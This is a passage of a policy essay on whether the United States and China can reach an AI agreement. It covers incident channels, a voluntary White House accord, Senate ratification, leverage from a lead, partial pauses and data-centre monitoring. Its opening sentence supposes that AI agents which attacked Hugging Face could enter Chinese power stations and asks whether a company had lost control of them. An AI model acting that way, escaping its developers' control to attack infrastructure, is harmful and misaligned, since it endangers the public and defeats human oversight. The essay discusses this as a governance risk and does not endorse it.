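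If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face got into Chinese power stations, Beijing could use an incident channel to ask whether an American company had lost control of them or the American government had sent them. But the two sides agreed only to talk, and set no limits on training, chips or research. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

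In public, Xi has sounded more open to restraint than Trump. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). Xi's remark did not commit China to anything, and Trump's position has since become less clear. Reuters reported in early November that Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

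The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed four days after Xi's visit ended, covers only American companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists the accord's measures as internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards, and says the White House was considering making them binding. For now they are voluntary (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). The accord could give American auditors useful practice, but China has no way to check their findings.

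Congress is another obstacle. Leicht and Singer thought in September that Congress was unlikely to pass even a domestic slowdown in time. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. A president could make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could drop it just as easily, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal.

### Whether a lead makes agreement likelier

Some people who want an agreement think the United States should get further ahead before asking for one. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage. Alexander thinks China would sign because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. If so, a tie would become more attractive to China as it fell further behind.

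An agreement would be difficult because the United States would have to accept equality with China in AI. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, reports one commentator's view that China might accept equality but would refuse any deal that kept it behind. Another commentator thinks Americans will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, there may be no deal that both countries would sign. Mowshowitz takes this problem seriously, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until someone signed them.

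A lead therefore helps in negotiations mainly if the leader is willing to trade it away. Chinese models are now only months behind, so the main thing the United States can offer is chips. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while seeking coordination, which Beijing could reasonably take as a proposal that China stay behind permanently. The September talks show that the controls have not stopped the two countries from talking, but they are no evidence that China would accept limits while the controls remain.

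Waiting also makes an agreement harder to check. Each year of racing leaves more chips to count and brings a covert project closer to success. But a Plan A designer argued under *Additional research for Plan A* that governments will be more willing to take drastic action once AI has had larger effects on the world. Inspection may therefore be easiest before politicians are willing to act. The designer proposed pushing for a deal as early as possible and continuing to try.

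Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would address the suspicion that the United States wants restraint only for others. If China carried on anyway, the United States could stop holding back before it lost its whole lead. That seems a better test of Chinese intentions than racing, because racing gives China a reason to race even if it didn't want to.

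### What a partial agreement would add to a lead

An agreement can give more time than a lead without being global or permanent. Scher and colleagues estimate that bringing China into an American pause would extend it from about six months to a couple of years. The United States stayed in the Iran agreement, which people often cite as a failure, for 28 months, more than twice the longest current estimate of the American lead over China.

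The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up if the United States halted development. If China agreed to work at half speed, without stopping, it would need about two years. American developers could then keep three months of their lead in reserve and have 21 months for safety work instead of nine.

Monitoring would be useful even if countries had not agreed to limit AI development. If each country could see what the other's data centres were doing, a leader that paused could prove it, and a rival that also wanted to slow down would not have to fear a hidden training run. Monitoring would also make limits easier to agree on later, because the equipment and inspectors would already be in place.

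If an agreement fails, its terms determine how much of the lead remains. If both countries freeze their AI where it is and the agreement fails after two years, the country that was eight months ahead is still roughly eight months ahead. If the agreement lets followers rise to a shared ceiling, the lead is gone when the agreement fails, and the race may restart with far more chips. The United States therefore has reason to prefer a freeze, and China has reason to insist on a shared ceiling.
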